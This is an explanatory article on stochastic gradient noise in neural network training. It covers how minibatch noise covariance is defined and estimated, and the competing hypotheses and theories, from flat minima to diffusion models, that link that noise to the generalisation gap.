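# Gradient noise as a predictor of generalisation in neural networks

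## What are gradient noise and the generalisation gap?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples. Most networks train on small random batches of examples instead of all of them at once, so each adjustment is based on an estimate with some random error, called gradient noise. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked whether the size of this noise, during training or in the finished network, indicates how well the network will perform on new data.

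### Loss, gradient and learning rate

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces training with the task of telling cats from dogs. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the network has to turn these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A loss function gives each answer a score that is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The average score over all N training examples is the training loss, L(w). With the examples fixed, it depends only on the weights w, and training is a search for weights that make it small.

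The gradient of the loss, G, is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss, and gradient descent repeats this many times:

w_new = w − ηG

The multiplier η is the learning rate. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that training is very slow if η is too small, and that the step may overshoot the minimum or the weights may diverge if it is too large.

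Computing G exactly for a single step requires a pass through every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces G with the average gradient over a random batch of B examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses the name SGD only for batches of one example and calls the general method mini-batch gradient descent, a compromise between fast steps and stable ones. Research papers mostly use SGD for both. With 50,000 training examples and a batch size of 32, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes about 1,560 steps.

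### Training error and test error

A low training loss doesn't guarantee a useful network. Hanada warns that a network could memorise its training examples, getting them all right but still failing on new ones. This is a real possibility for modern networks, which often have more weights than training examples. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which standard networks fitted images with randomly assigned labels. Because random labels contain no pattern to learn, the networks could fit them only by memorising.

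Researchers keep back a test set, which plays no part in training. The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the same share for the test set. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalisation gap as the error rate over the whole distribution of possible data minus the training error. Nobody can measure the error rate over the whole distribution exactly, so researchers use the test error as an estimate. A network that misclassifies 0.5% of its training images and 12.5% of its test images has an estimated gap of 12 percentage points.

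A network can have a small gap and still be poor, because it may do badly on both the training and test sets. This matters little when every network under comparison fits its training data almost perfectly, because the gap is then nearly equal to the test error. Jiang and colleagues designed their main experiment this way, training 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Nearly all the networks passed 99% training accuracy, but their gaps still differed widely. Something other than the fit to the training data must explain those differences, and gradient noise is one candidate.

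### The covariance of minibatch noise

Every training example i has its own gradient gᵢ, the gradient of the loss on that example alone. These per-example gradients differ, because the change of weights that helps with one photograph may do nothing for the next or make it worse. The full gradient G is their average, and their spread around it is the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (gᵢ − G)(gᵢ − G)ᵀ

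The diagonal of C holds one variance for each weight. Their sum, the trace tr(C), is the gradient variance, and it equals the average squared distance between a per-example gradient and G.

C depends on the network's weights, so it changes during training. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) show in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* that if no example can have a negative loss and the average loss is zero, then C is zero, because every example's loss is at its minimum and every per-example gradient is therefore zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero without reaching it, so in practice C shrinks but doesn't vanish. Comparing gradient variance between finished networks can therefore be misleading if some of them trained for longer than others. Jiang and colleagues addressed this by stopping each network when its cross-entropy reached about 0.01.

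Minibatch noise is the batch gradient minus the full gradient. It averages to zero over all possible batches, so the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. The typical size of the noise depends on the covariance C of the per-example gradients, the batch size B and how the batch is drawn.

Suppose first that the B examples come from the training set with replacement, so that the same example can turn up twice. The draws are then independent. The covariance of a sum of B independent draws is BC, and dividing the sum by B to get an average divides the covariance by B². The noise covariance is therefore

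C/B

In practice a batch normally contains B different examples. Boresta, De Santis and Lucidi (2025), in *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling*, work out the total variance for this case, and the same argument holds for the whole matrix. Draws without replacement are slightly negatively correlated, because an example with an unusually large gradient, once in the batch, can't appear there again. The size of the correlation follows from a neat observation. When the batch is the entire training set there is no noise at all, so the covariances between pairs have to cancel the variances exactly, and this forces each pair to have covariance −C/(N−1). A batch of B examples has B(B−1) ordered pairs. Adding their contribution gives

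C/B − ((B−1)/B) · C/(N−1) = ((N−B)/(N−1)) · C/B

Four training examples and a single weight are enough to check the formula. Let the per-example gradients be 1, 3, 5 and 7, with mean 4 and variance 5. Batches of two drawn with replacement have a noise variance of 5/2 = 2.5. Without replacement there are six possible batches, with means 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, whose variance is 10/6, or about 1.67. The formula gives the same value, (2/3) × 2.5.

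Some papers write the correction as 1 − B/N. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) prove the matrix version in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* and point out that the two forms agree, because 1 − B/N is used with a covariance whose denominator is N−1, whereas C has N. For ordinary batch sizes the correction hardly matters. With 50,000 examples and a batch of 32, it lowers the noise variance by about 0.06%, so C/B is an excellent approximation. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) use C/B in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* for this case, where the batch is far smaller than the dataset.

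Neither formula requires the noise to follow a bell curve. Both imply that changing the batch size while holding the weights fixed scales the noise by the same factor in every direction, so how noisy each weight is relative to the others depends only on C.

### From the gradient to the update

SGD multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate before changing the weights, so the noise in the weights is η times the noise in the gradient. Covariances scale with the square of such a factor, and the noise in one update has covariance

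η²C/B

For a network with tr(C) = 128, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1, the total noise variance in the gradient is 128/32 = 4, which corresponds to a typical error of length 2. The noise variance in the update is 0.1² × 4 = 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of length 0.2.

Much of the literature uses η/B instead of η²/B because a larger learning rate needs fewer steps to cover the same distance. In ten steps of the example above, the noise variance adds up to roughly 0.4, provided that C stays about the same and the batches are independent. If both settings are doubled, to a learning rate of 0.2 and a batch size of 64, each update has a noise variance of 0.2² × 128/64 = 0.08, but five steps cover the distance that took ten before, so the total is again roughly 0.4. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, make the argument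 precise by treating SGD as an approximation to a continuous random process in which η and B appear only as η/B. When they trained the same image network with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, and then with both numbers five times larger, the learning curves nearly coincided. Ziyin and colleagues show that the equivalence fails when the learning rate is large or the batch very small.

### Flat and sharp solutions

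Many settings of the weights can give almost the same low training loss, but they may differ in sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights are perturbed. Around a flat solution, the loss rises slowly. Researchers usually measure sharpness using the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction.

Researchers have long thought that flat solutions generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives two reasons for this idea. A flat solution needs less numerical precision to write down, which makes it simpler in that sense, and small changes to its weights don't move the boundary between classes across nearby examples. The paper also describes a serious difficulty, which is that in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by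 ten changes common measures of sharpness but leaves every output the same. Its experiments found sharp solutions that generalise very well, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) likewise found sharper solutions that went with better generalisation. Flatness is therefore at best a partial guide, but it matters here because the best-known explanation of why noisy training might help depends on it.

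### Two hypotheses with opposite signs

The first hypothesis, which concerns the training process, is that a larger η/B, and so noisier updates, should lead to a smaller generalisation gap. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who are among its main proponents, argue that a higher ratio steers SGD towards flatter solutions, which often generalise better. By 2019 the belief was common enough that Jiang and colleagues listed it among the field's standard expectations, stating that smaller batches and higher learning rates (up to some maximum) reduce the gap.

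The second hypothesis is that networks with a larger gradient variance tr(C), measured at the final weights, should have a larger generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues reported this pattern in the same paper and believed they were the first to observe it.

More gradient noise is supposed to be a good sign under one hypothesis and a bad sign under the other. The hypotheses are compatible because they are about different factors of η²C/B. The researcher chooses η and B before training, while C depends on the data and the weights, and may well be smaller at the end of training in a network trained with a larger η/B. The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) cites both studies in which the noise of SGD improves generalisation and a theoretical result that generalisation benefits from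 a high gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For one weight, this ratio is the squared mean of its gradient over the examples divided by the variance, so more gradient variance means a lower ratio, other things being equal.

### Prediction and cause

Test error is easy to measure directly when labelled examples are plentiful, but often they aren't, and the network can't learn from any that are held back. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, for instance, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation, the checks that guide choices during development. A good predictor would rank trained networks by their likely gap without any held-out labels. The predictor could either rise or fall as the gap grows, so long as the direction is known and consistent across settings.

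A predictor that worked during training could also save computation by showing which runs to abandon or when to stop one. The common way to choose a stopping point is to hold out part of the data for validation, train on the rest, note the epoch at which validation performance peaks, and then retrain on all the data for that many epochs. *Optimization Variance* (2021) argues that the best stopping point when training on part of the data may not be the best when training on all of it. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) had earlier proposed using the gradient variance to decide when to stop. Under this method, training ends once the gradient is so small relative to the spread of the per-example gradients that it probably carries no more information about data beyond the training set.

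None of these uses requires gradient noise to affect the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two situations that produce the same correlation between a measured quantity and the gap. In the first, changing the learning rate lowers the quantity, which in turn shrinks the gap. In the second, the learning rate affects both, and the quantity has no influence on the gap. The quantity can be used to rank networks that differ in learning rate in either situation, but lowering it by some other means would help only in the first.

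The first hypothesis makes a causal claim that researchers can test by changing η and B, although changing either also alters how quickly the network trains. The second starts from a correlation, and researchers cannot set the final gradient variance directly. They could add a penalty on this variance to the loss and see whether the gap shrinks. Jiang and colleagues explain that a failure to shrink the gap would settle little, because the penalty may make the loss harder to minimise or duplicate an effect that SGD already has.

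## How is gradient noise measured?

Researchers choose η and B but have to estimate the gradient variance tr(C), and different methods can give different estimates for the same network.

### Variance over individual examples

The most direct method is to hold the weights fixed, draw n training examples at random and compute the gradient gᵢ of each one. If ḡ is the average of these n gradients, the estimate is

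tr(C) ≈ (1/(n−1)) Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

The divisor is n−1 because the sampled gradients lie slightly closer to their own average than to the full gradient G. Dividing by n would give an estimate that is, on average, only (n−1)/n of the true value.

That error is tiny in a large sample, but ‖ḡ‖², the squared length of the average gradient, can still greatly overestimate ‖G‖², because the noise left after averaging n gradients adds tr(C)/n to it on average. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes both errors in a signal-to-noise ratio computed from minibatch gradients. If tr(C) is 128, ‖G‖² is 1 and the sample has 128 examples, the uncorrected estimates are about 127 for the variance and about 2 for ‖G‖². Their ratio is about 64, half the true value of 128. Subtracting the estimated tr(C)/n from ‖ḡ‖² corrects the overestimate of ‖G‖².

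### Variance across minibatches

Standard training software computes the average gradient of a batch without keeping the individual ones. It is therefore easier to measure gradient noise from several batch gradients, all computed at the same weights. Their variance, summed over the weights, estimates tr(C)/B, and multiplying by the batch size B gives an estimate of tr(C). Without this multiplication, a network measured with batches of 32 would seem to have eight times the gradient variance of an identical network measured with batches of 256. Nakai and colleagues define their variance across minibatches without the factor B, so their values are comparable only between networks measured with the same batch size.

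If the batches come from successive training steps, the weights change between them, so the measured spread includes changes in G itself. Training on several devices at once can avoid this problem. Each of R devices computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, B/R examples, before the devices pool their results, so all R gradients are computed at the same weights. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use these gradients in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*. For each weight, their method averages the squared gradients, subtracts the square of the average gradient, and multiplies by B/(R−1). This factor is the product of the small-sample correction, R/(R−1), and the number of examples per device, B/R. With eight devices and a batch of 1,024, it is 1,024/7, or about 146.

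### The two-batch-size method

McCandlish and colleagues found a way to estimate tr(C) from the lengths of gradients alone. A batch gradient is the full gradient plus noise that averages to zero. When its length is squared, the product of the two parts also averages to zero, which leaves

average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖G‖² + tr(C)/B

Small batches therefore have longer gradients on average, and the difference in length reveals the noise. Measuring at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns, whose solutions are

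‖G‖² ≈ (B_big‖g_big‖² − B_small‖g_small‖²) / (B_big − B_small)

tr(C) ≈ (‖g_small‖² − ‖g_big‖²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

Both estimates are unbiased. Suppose the squared length averages 5 for batches of 32 and 1.125 for batches of 1,024. The first formula then gives ‖G‖² = (1,152 − 160)/992 = 1, and the second gives tr(C) = 3.875/0.03027 ≈ 128.

The gradient noise scale is the ratio tr(C)/‖G‖², which is 128 here. It is the batch size at which the noise has the same average squared length as the full gradient. In a batch of 128 examples, that length is 128/128 = 1. The gradient is mostly noise in smaller batches and mostly signal in much larger ones.

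McCandlish and colleagues introduced the ratio to predict the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few training steps. They state that their argument applies only to how fast the training loss falls, not to generalisation. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) published noise scale measurements from 433 training runs on images and text, and they also warn that the noise scale gives no direct information about generalisation. Any claim that it predicts the generalisation gap therefore needs support from other theory or from experiments.

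### Dividing by a gradient close to zero

The estimates of tr(C) and ‖G‖² are each unbiased, but their ratio isn't, because a chance underestimate of ‖G‖² raises the ratio by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. McCandlish and colleagues reduce this bias by taking a moving average of each quantity over many steps before dividing. In tests on a language model, Aach and colleagues found that a moving average that kept 90% of its old value at each update gave noisy estimates, while one that kept 99.9% reacted slowly to real changes.

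Smoothing helps less as training approaches a minimum, because G shrinks towards zero. If tr(C) in the earlier example is still 128 but ‖G‖² has fallen to 0.01, the true noise scale is 12,800. The expected squared lengths are then 4.01 for the small batches and 0.135 for the large ones. If the small-batch measurement is 4% too high, the estimated noise scale more than doubles, to about 27,600. If it is 8% too high, the estimate of ‖G‖² becomes negative and the ratio is meaningless, even though the estimate of tr(C) is only about 8% too high.

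The version of the ratio that Nakai and colleagues use is more fragile still. They compute a separate ratio for each of the network's d weights and then average the results:

(1/d) Σ Varᵢ / (ḡᵢ² + ε)

Here Varᵢ is the variance of weight i's gradient across minibatches, ḡᵢ is its mean, and ε is a small, arbitrary constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a network has two weights whose gradients both have variance 1, but one has a mean of 1 and the other a mean of 0.001. Summing before dividing gives a ratio of about 2. Averaging the separate ratios gives about 495,000 if ε is 10⁻⁸, but about 4,950, a hundred times less, if ε is 10⁻⁴.

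In a well-trained network, most weights resemble the second one. If the true mean for a weight is zero and the noise follows a bell curve, the ratio without ε has no finite expected value, so the average wouldn't converge with more runs. A poor result for this measure is therefore weak evidence against gradient variance as a predictor, since the division may have obscured the effect of the variance.

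The noise scale also depends on the learning rate and batch size of the run in which it is measured. McCandlish and colleagues explain this with a model in which each example's loss is a slightly shifted copy of the same simple bowl, so the gradient variance is the same everywhere. Minibatch noise keeps SGD from settling at the bottom. A larger ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, pushes the weights further up the sides, which increases ‖G‖² and so reduces the noise scale. With a single weight and curvature h, the noise scale is about 2B/(ηh).

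They tested the prediction on a network that reads house numbers in photographs. Partway through training, they cut η/B to a sixteenth of its value by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both. The noise scale rose about sixteenfold, then fell back when they restored the settings. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, repeated the test on a language model with 111 million weights and found that changing the learning rate had the predicted effect but changing the batch size did not.

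This dependence complicates any comparison with the generalisation gap. Among networks trained with different learning rates, those with a small η/B will tend to have a high noise scale and, under the first hypothesis, a large gap. The noise scale could then correlate with the gap even if per-example gradients were unrelated to generalisation. Researchers can partly guard against this by reporting tr(C) and ‖G‖² separately, as Aach and colleagues do in their dataset.

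### Other choices that change the number

Some studies sum the variance over all weights and others take the mean, and the two can rank networks differently. A network with one million weights and tr(C) = 128 has a smaller sum than one with four million weights and tr(C) = 256, but twice the mean variance per weight. The choice does not affect the ranking of networks of the same size. The number of weights cancels in the gradient noise scale.

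Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step. If it stays on during the measurement, the same example gives a different gradient each time, which adds to the variance. McCandlish and colleagues found that similar randomness can greatly affect the noise scale. They compared two networks that compress and reconstruct images, with the same architecture except that one added random noise internally. The noise scale averaged about 10 for that network and 2 for the other. With dropout off, the measurement reflects only differences between examples, but it no longer describes the noise present during training.

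Batch normalisation also complicates the measurement, because it makes an example's gradient depend on which other examples are in the batch. During training, it rescales the signals inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. Researchers can remove this dependence by replacing the batch statistics with fixed averages. The rescaling then becomes a constant multiplication, which they can leave as a separate step or fold into the weights of the previous layer.

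Folding leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters the gradients. If it multiplies a weight by ten, the loss becomes ten times less sensitive to a given change in that weight, so the weight's gradient is ten times smaller and its gradient variance a hundred times smaller. Gradient variance therefore changes with rescaling, as common measures of sharpness do. The per-coordinate ratio of Nakai and colleagues has the advantage of staying the same, apart from the effect of ε, because rescaling a weight multiplies the variance and squared mean of its gradient by the same factor.

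Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, so that large or noisy gradients don't produce disproportionately large steps. The noise in Adam's updates is therefore distributed differently from the noise in the raw gradients. McCandlish and colleagues tried applying Adam's division before measuring the noise scale and reported mixed results. Aach and colleagues trained all their networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but recorded the gradients before AdamW processed them. Because they didn't save AdamW's running averages, nobody can reconstruct the adjusted noise scale from their data.

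Naganuma and colleagues instead derive a noise scale to suit the optimiser. For an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, they replace tr(C)/‖G‖² with

(Σ σᵢ)² / (Σ |Gᵢ|)²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i's gradient over examples. They used both versions to adjust the batch size while training a language model with 160 million weights. With the sign-based optimiser, the matched version led to a final validation loss of 3.84, compared with 3.89 for the standard one. The test concerned training efficiency, so it doesn't show which version would better predict the generalisation gap. They also leave open how to account for the running averages in AdamW.

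### Cost and cheaper methods

Storing per-example gradients soon becomes impractical. One gradient for a network with one billion weights takes 4 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per number, so a hundred of them take 400 gigabytes. A researcher can avoid this by keeping only the running sum of the gradients and the running sum of their squared lengths, because tr(C) is the average squared length minus ‖G‖². Computing the gradients one at a time is still slow, because modern processors are efficient only when they handle many examples together.

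Gray and colleagues credit Ian Goodfellow with a shortcut for some layers. In a simple fully connected layer, the gradient of each weight is the product of one input to the layer and the slope of the loss with respect to one output. The squared length of the layer's whole gradient is therefore the sum of the squared inputs times the sum of the squared slopes. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means squaring 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

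The shortcut is less convenient for text, where a single example contains many tokens (words or pieces of words) and its gradient is a sum over all of them. The gradient's squared length involves every pair of tokens, which is nearly 17 million pairs for a text of 4,096 tokens. Gray and colleagues propose computing each example's gradient during the normal training calculation instead. The extra arithmetic doesn't grow as a share of the total when texts get longer, but moving the large intermediate results in and out of memory slows training.

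The method from Gray and colleagues that needs the least computation measures gradient noise only in the normalisation layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These layers rescale the signals using about one adjustable number per unit, whereas a fully connected layer has one for every pair of units. The program they wrote measures per-example gradients in these layers without slowing training. In their 111-million-weight model, the noise scale of the whole network was about 1.4 times that of the normalisation layers, and the two rose and fell closely together.

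The shortcut estimates the noise scale well, but it doesn't directly give the gradient variance of the whole network, which is a drawback for the second hypothesis. The ratio tr(C)/‖G‖² is similar in normalisation layers and in the rest of the network, but Gray and colleagues found that tr(C) and ‖G‖² are each much smaller in the normalisation layers.

The two-batch-size method adds almost no computation when several devices share a batch. Each device's own gradient serves as the small-batch gradient and the pooled one as the large-batch gradient, so the only extra work is computing their lengths. The method also works on a single device if it processes a large batch in several pieces. Gray and colleagues found in simulations that, for a given number of examples, the smallest possible small batch always gave the least uncertainty, so per-example gradients (a batch of one) are best. The size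 of the large batch made no difference. Aach and colleagues found that the ratio between the two batch sizes had little effect on the measured noise scale. The two findings are compatible because the choice of batch sizes can change the spread of the estimates without changing their average.

The estimator of Naganuma and colleagues compares the gradients from all the devices and keeps a separate variance for each weight. In a standard set-up, each device must store one extra copy of the gradient and exchange squared gradients as well as the gradients themselves. Drawing a second, independent batch at every step is simpler but uses more data. *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates* (2025) compared this option with a method that needs only one batch per step. With a single pass through the data, the two-batch option allowed half as many updates and ended with a much higher loss.

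Most of this computation is needed because the noise is measured during training. A researcher can freeze the weights of a finished network and run as many batches as necessary. Gray and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with parts of the data left out, which shows how uncertain the estimate is and therefore how long to keep measuring.

### Is one number enough?

The trace tr(C) adds up the noise in all directions, regardless of how it is distributed among them. For example, a network with two weights might have a loss that curves steeply along the first (curvature 10) and gently along the second (curvature 0.1). If the noise variance is 127 along the first and 1 along the second, tr(C) is 128, and swapping the two variances leaves it unchanged. But noise affects the loss far more in the steep direction. Weighting each variance by the curvature in its direction gives tr(HC), which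 is about 1,270 before the swap and 23 after.

McCandlish and colleagues originally derived a noise scale that weights the noise by curvature, tr(HC)/(GᵀHG). It reduces to tr(C)/‖G‖² only if the curvature is the same in every direction, an assumption they call unrealistic. In their experiments, the two versions usually differed by a small constant factor. The full version predicted the critical batch size somewhat better on the house-number task, but measuring it required trying many step sizes along gradients from batches of various sizes. The direction of the noise could matter more for an explanation of generalisation that depends on flatness than it does for training speed.

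The variance can also be misleading if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples, of which 999 have gradients at a squared distance of 28 from the mean and one has a gradient at a squared distance of 100,000. The gradient variance is then about 128. A random sample of 100 examples has a 90% chance of missing the extreme one, which gives an estimate of about 28. A sample that includes it gives about 1,030. Most estimates would therefore be far too low, even though the method is unbiased.

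Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that real gradient noise is heavy-tailed. They described it with a family of distributions whose tail index α is 2 for a bell curve and lower for heavier tails, with infinite variance whenever α is below 2. They found heavy tails in every setting they tried. Batches from a finite training set can produce only finitely many gradients, so the variance can't actually be infinite, but such a distribution might still approximate the noise better than a bell curve does. Gray and colleagues note that whether the noise is heavy-tailed matters for how easily SGD escapes sharp minima, since heavy-tailed noise produces occasional very large jumps.

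Two replies disputed the finding. Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, found that a bell curve described the noise best for batches of 256 or more, at least early in training. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) objected in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* that the original analysis had pooled the noise of all the weights as if it came from one distribution. Some weights have much noisier gradients than others, so pooling them produces heavy tails even if the noise in each weight follows a bell curve. When Xie and colleagues measured the variation across minibatches instead, they found approximately bell-shaped noise. This objection seriously weakens the original evidence, though it doesn't rule out heavy tails when batches are small.

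In *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020) derived an upper bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks as the tails become heavier, and found that the tail index tracked the gap in experiments. Their index describes the random path that the weights take during training, which depends on η and B as well as on the data. The result is therefore closer to the first hypothesis than to the second, and it doesn't show that heavy-tailed per-example gradients in a finished network predict a small gap.

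## Why might noisier updates lead to better generalisation?

Theorists have offered three main explanations for why minibatch noise might improve generalisation, even though it makes each update a poorer estimate of the direction in which the training loss falls. Noise may shake the weights out of narrow regions of low loss, as heat shakes particles loose. It may prevent SGD from staying at solutions where the curvature varies widely between examples. Or the finite size of SGD's steps may have the same effect as a penalty on gradient variance. A larger η/B can help under each explanation, but only the comparison with heat implies that η and B matter solely through their ratio.

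### Noise as temperature

The diffusion model is the continuous approximation to SGD mentioned earlier, in which η and B appear only as η/B:

dw = −G dt + √(η/B) · C^(1/2) dW

Here dW is a small random increment of Brownian motion, the jitter of a particle in a fluid. Each step of SGD advances the time t by η. The ratio η/B sets the strength of the noise, so it acts as a temperature. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) applies this model to training runs in which the learning rate changes, with η/B at each moment as the intensity of the noise.

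Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out where the weights end up if the learning rate stays constant. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian, that C is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl. Under these assumptions, the weights keep moving around the minimum with a Gaussian distribution. For a single weight with curvature h and gradient variance c, the variance of this distribution is ηc/(2Bh). With η = 0.1, B = 32, h = 10 and c = 128, the variance is 0.02. Raising the batch size to 128 reduces it to 0.005.

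To explain generalisation, the model also has to say which minimum the weights will hover around. Jastrzębski and colleagues answered this for a simplified case in which the gradient variance σ² is the same in every direction and at every setting of the weights. After a long enough time, the probability of finding the weights at a given point is proportional to exp(−2L/T), where L is the training loss and T = ησ²/B. The total probability near a minimum depends on both its depth and its breadth. For two minima F and S,

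p_F / p_S = √(det H_S / det H_F) · exp(2(L_S − L_F)/T)

where det H is the product of the curvatures in all directions.

Suppose that minimum F is flat, with curvature 1 and loss 0.02, and that minimum S is sharp, with curvature 100 and loss 0.01. At T = 0.02, the weights are 3.7 times as likely to be near F as near S. At T = 0.002, they are about 2,200 times as likely to be near S. Raising the temperature therefore makes a minimum's breadth matter more relative to its depth.

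But if both minima have the same loss, the exponential equals 1, and F is ten times as likely as S at every temperature. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are close to this case, so the formula alone doesn't explain why more noise would lead them to flatter solutions.

A more promising explanation for such networks applies when the minima form a connected valley. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes a result in which SGD drifts steadily along the valley floor, reducing the trace of the Hessian until it reaches the flattest part. A loss of ½h(u)v² shows why, where u is the position along the valley, v is the distance from its floor and h(u) is the curvature across it. The slope along the valley is ½h′(u)v², which is zero on the floor. When noise moves the weights off the floor, this slope pushes them towards lower curvature. If the noise covariance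 C equals the Hessian, the average push is η/(4B) times the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley, so a larger η/B speeds up the drift.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also assumed that C = H in their main derivation, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, warned that relationships derived from it may not hold more generally. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that deep networks typically violate the conditions it needs. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with a perfect fit to the training data, because Jastrzębski and colleagues put the bottom of the bowl at zero loss, where C is zero but H is not. The push towards flatter regions should therefore fade as the training loss approaches zero.

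### Depth, breadth and the size of the training set

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave a statistical reason to prefer broad minima. The Bayesian evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over all the settings of the weights that seemed plausible beforehand. A narrow minimum contributes little to this average, however well it fits, because few settings lie inside it. Around a minimum, the logarithm of the evidence is approximately

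−(summed loss + ½ Σ ln(hᵢ/λ))

where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i and λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. The formula answers part of the objection that rescaling a network's layers changes its sharpness but not its outputs. An equivalent rescaled network needs a rescaled penalty too, and the ratio hᵢ/λ stays the same.

The evidence uses the loss summed over all N training examples, not the average, so Smith and Le's temperature includes N and is ηN/B. With η = 0.1 and N = 50,000, it is 156 for a batch size of 32 and 39 for a batch size of 128. Extra training examples deepen every minimum of the summed loss, so keeping the same balance between depth and breadth requires more noise. For networks trained on the same number of examples, ηN/B and η/B give the same ranking.

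Smith and Le expected an intermediate amount of noise to be best, because too little leaves the weights in sharp minima and too much keeps them out of deep ones. The best batch size should be proportional to ηN, the learning rate times the number of training examples, and their experiments on a small network supported this. If a batch size of 32 is best for 50,000 examples, 64 should be best for 100,000 at the same learning rate. They also extended the formula to momentum, a common method that adds a fraction m of the previous update to the current one. Momentum divides the temperature by 1 − m, so the usual m = 0.9 makes the temperature ten times higher.

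Their proof that noise favours minima with high evidence covers only noise of equal size in all directions. Minibatch noise varies in size with direction, so for SGD they relied on the similarity between the two cases and on experiments.

### When is the diffusion model valid?

The proofs that SGD follows the diffusion require a very small learning rate η. But if η shrinks to zero while the batch size B stays fixed, so does the temperature η/B. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) note that gradient flow, the continuous, noise-free version of gradient descent, already approximates SGD with an error proportional to η. A proof that the diffusion has an error of the same order therefore doesn't show that its noise term improves the approximation.

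Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, tested the model at realistic learning rates. Simulating the diffusion directly would require the full gradient and its covariance at every tiny step, so they devised a method that needs less computation. It replaces each SGD step with l steps of size η/l, and builds each gradient from two independent batches with weights (1 + √(2l−1))/2 and (1 − √(2l−1))/2. For l = 4, these are about 1.82 and −0.82. The weights add up to 1, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares add up to 4, which makes the noise covariance four times larger. This exactly offsets the smaller steps, so the total noise stays the same while the motion becomes smoother. Li and colleagues proved that the method converges to the diffusion as l grows.

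On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the simulation's accuracy curves matched those of SGD. Multiplying both settings by eight, to 1,024 and 6.4, made the curves diverge. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, was the same in both cases, so the curves diverged because the steps had become too large.

Li and colleagues also derived a way to predict when the linear scaling rule breaks down for networks with normalisation layers. The rule multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, which keeps η/B constant. They proved that the rule can't preserve the long-run behaviour of the weights and gradients, within a chosen tolerance, once the batch size is too large. With the tolerance that worked well in their experiments, the limit is roughly twice the gradient noise scale tr(C)/‖G‖², measured in a run with a small batch. If the noise scale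 is 128, the rule should fail above a batch size of about 256.

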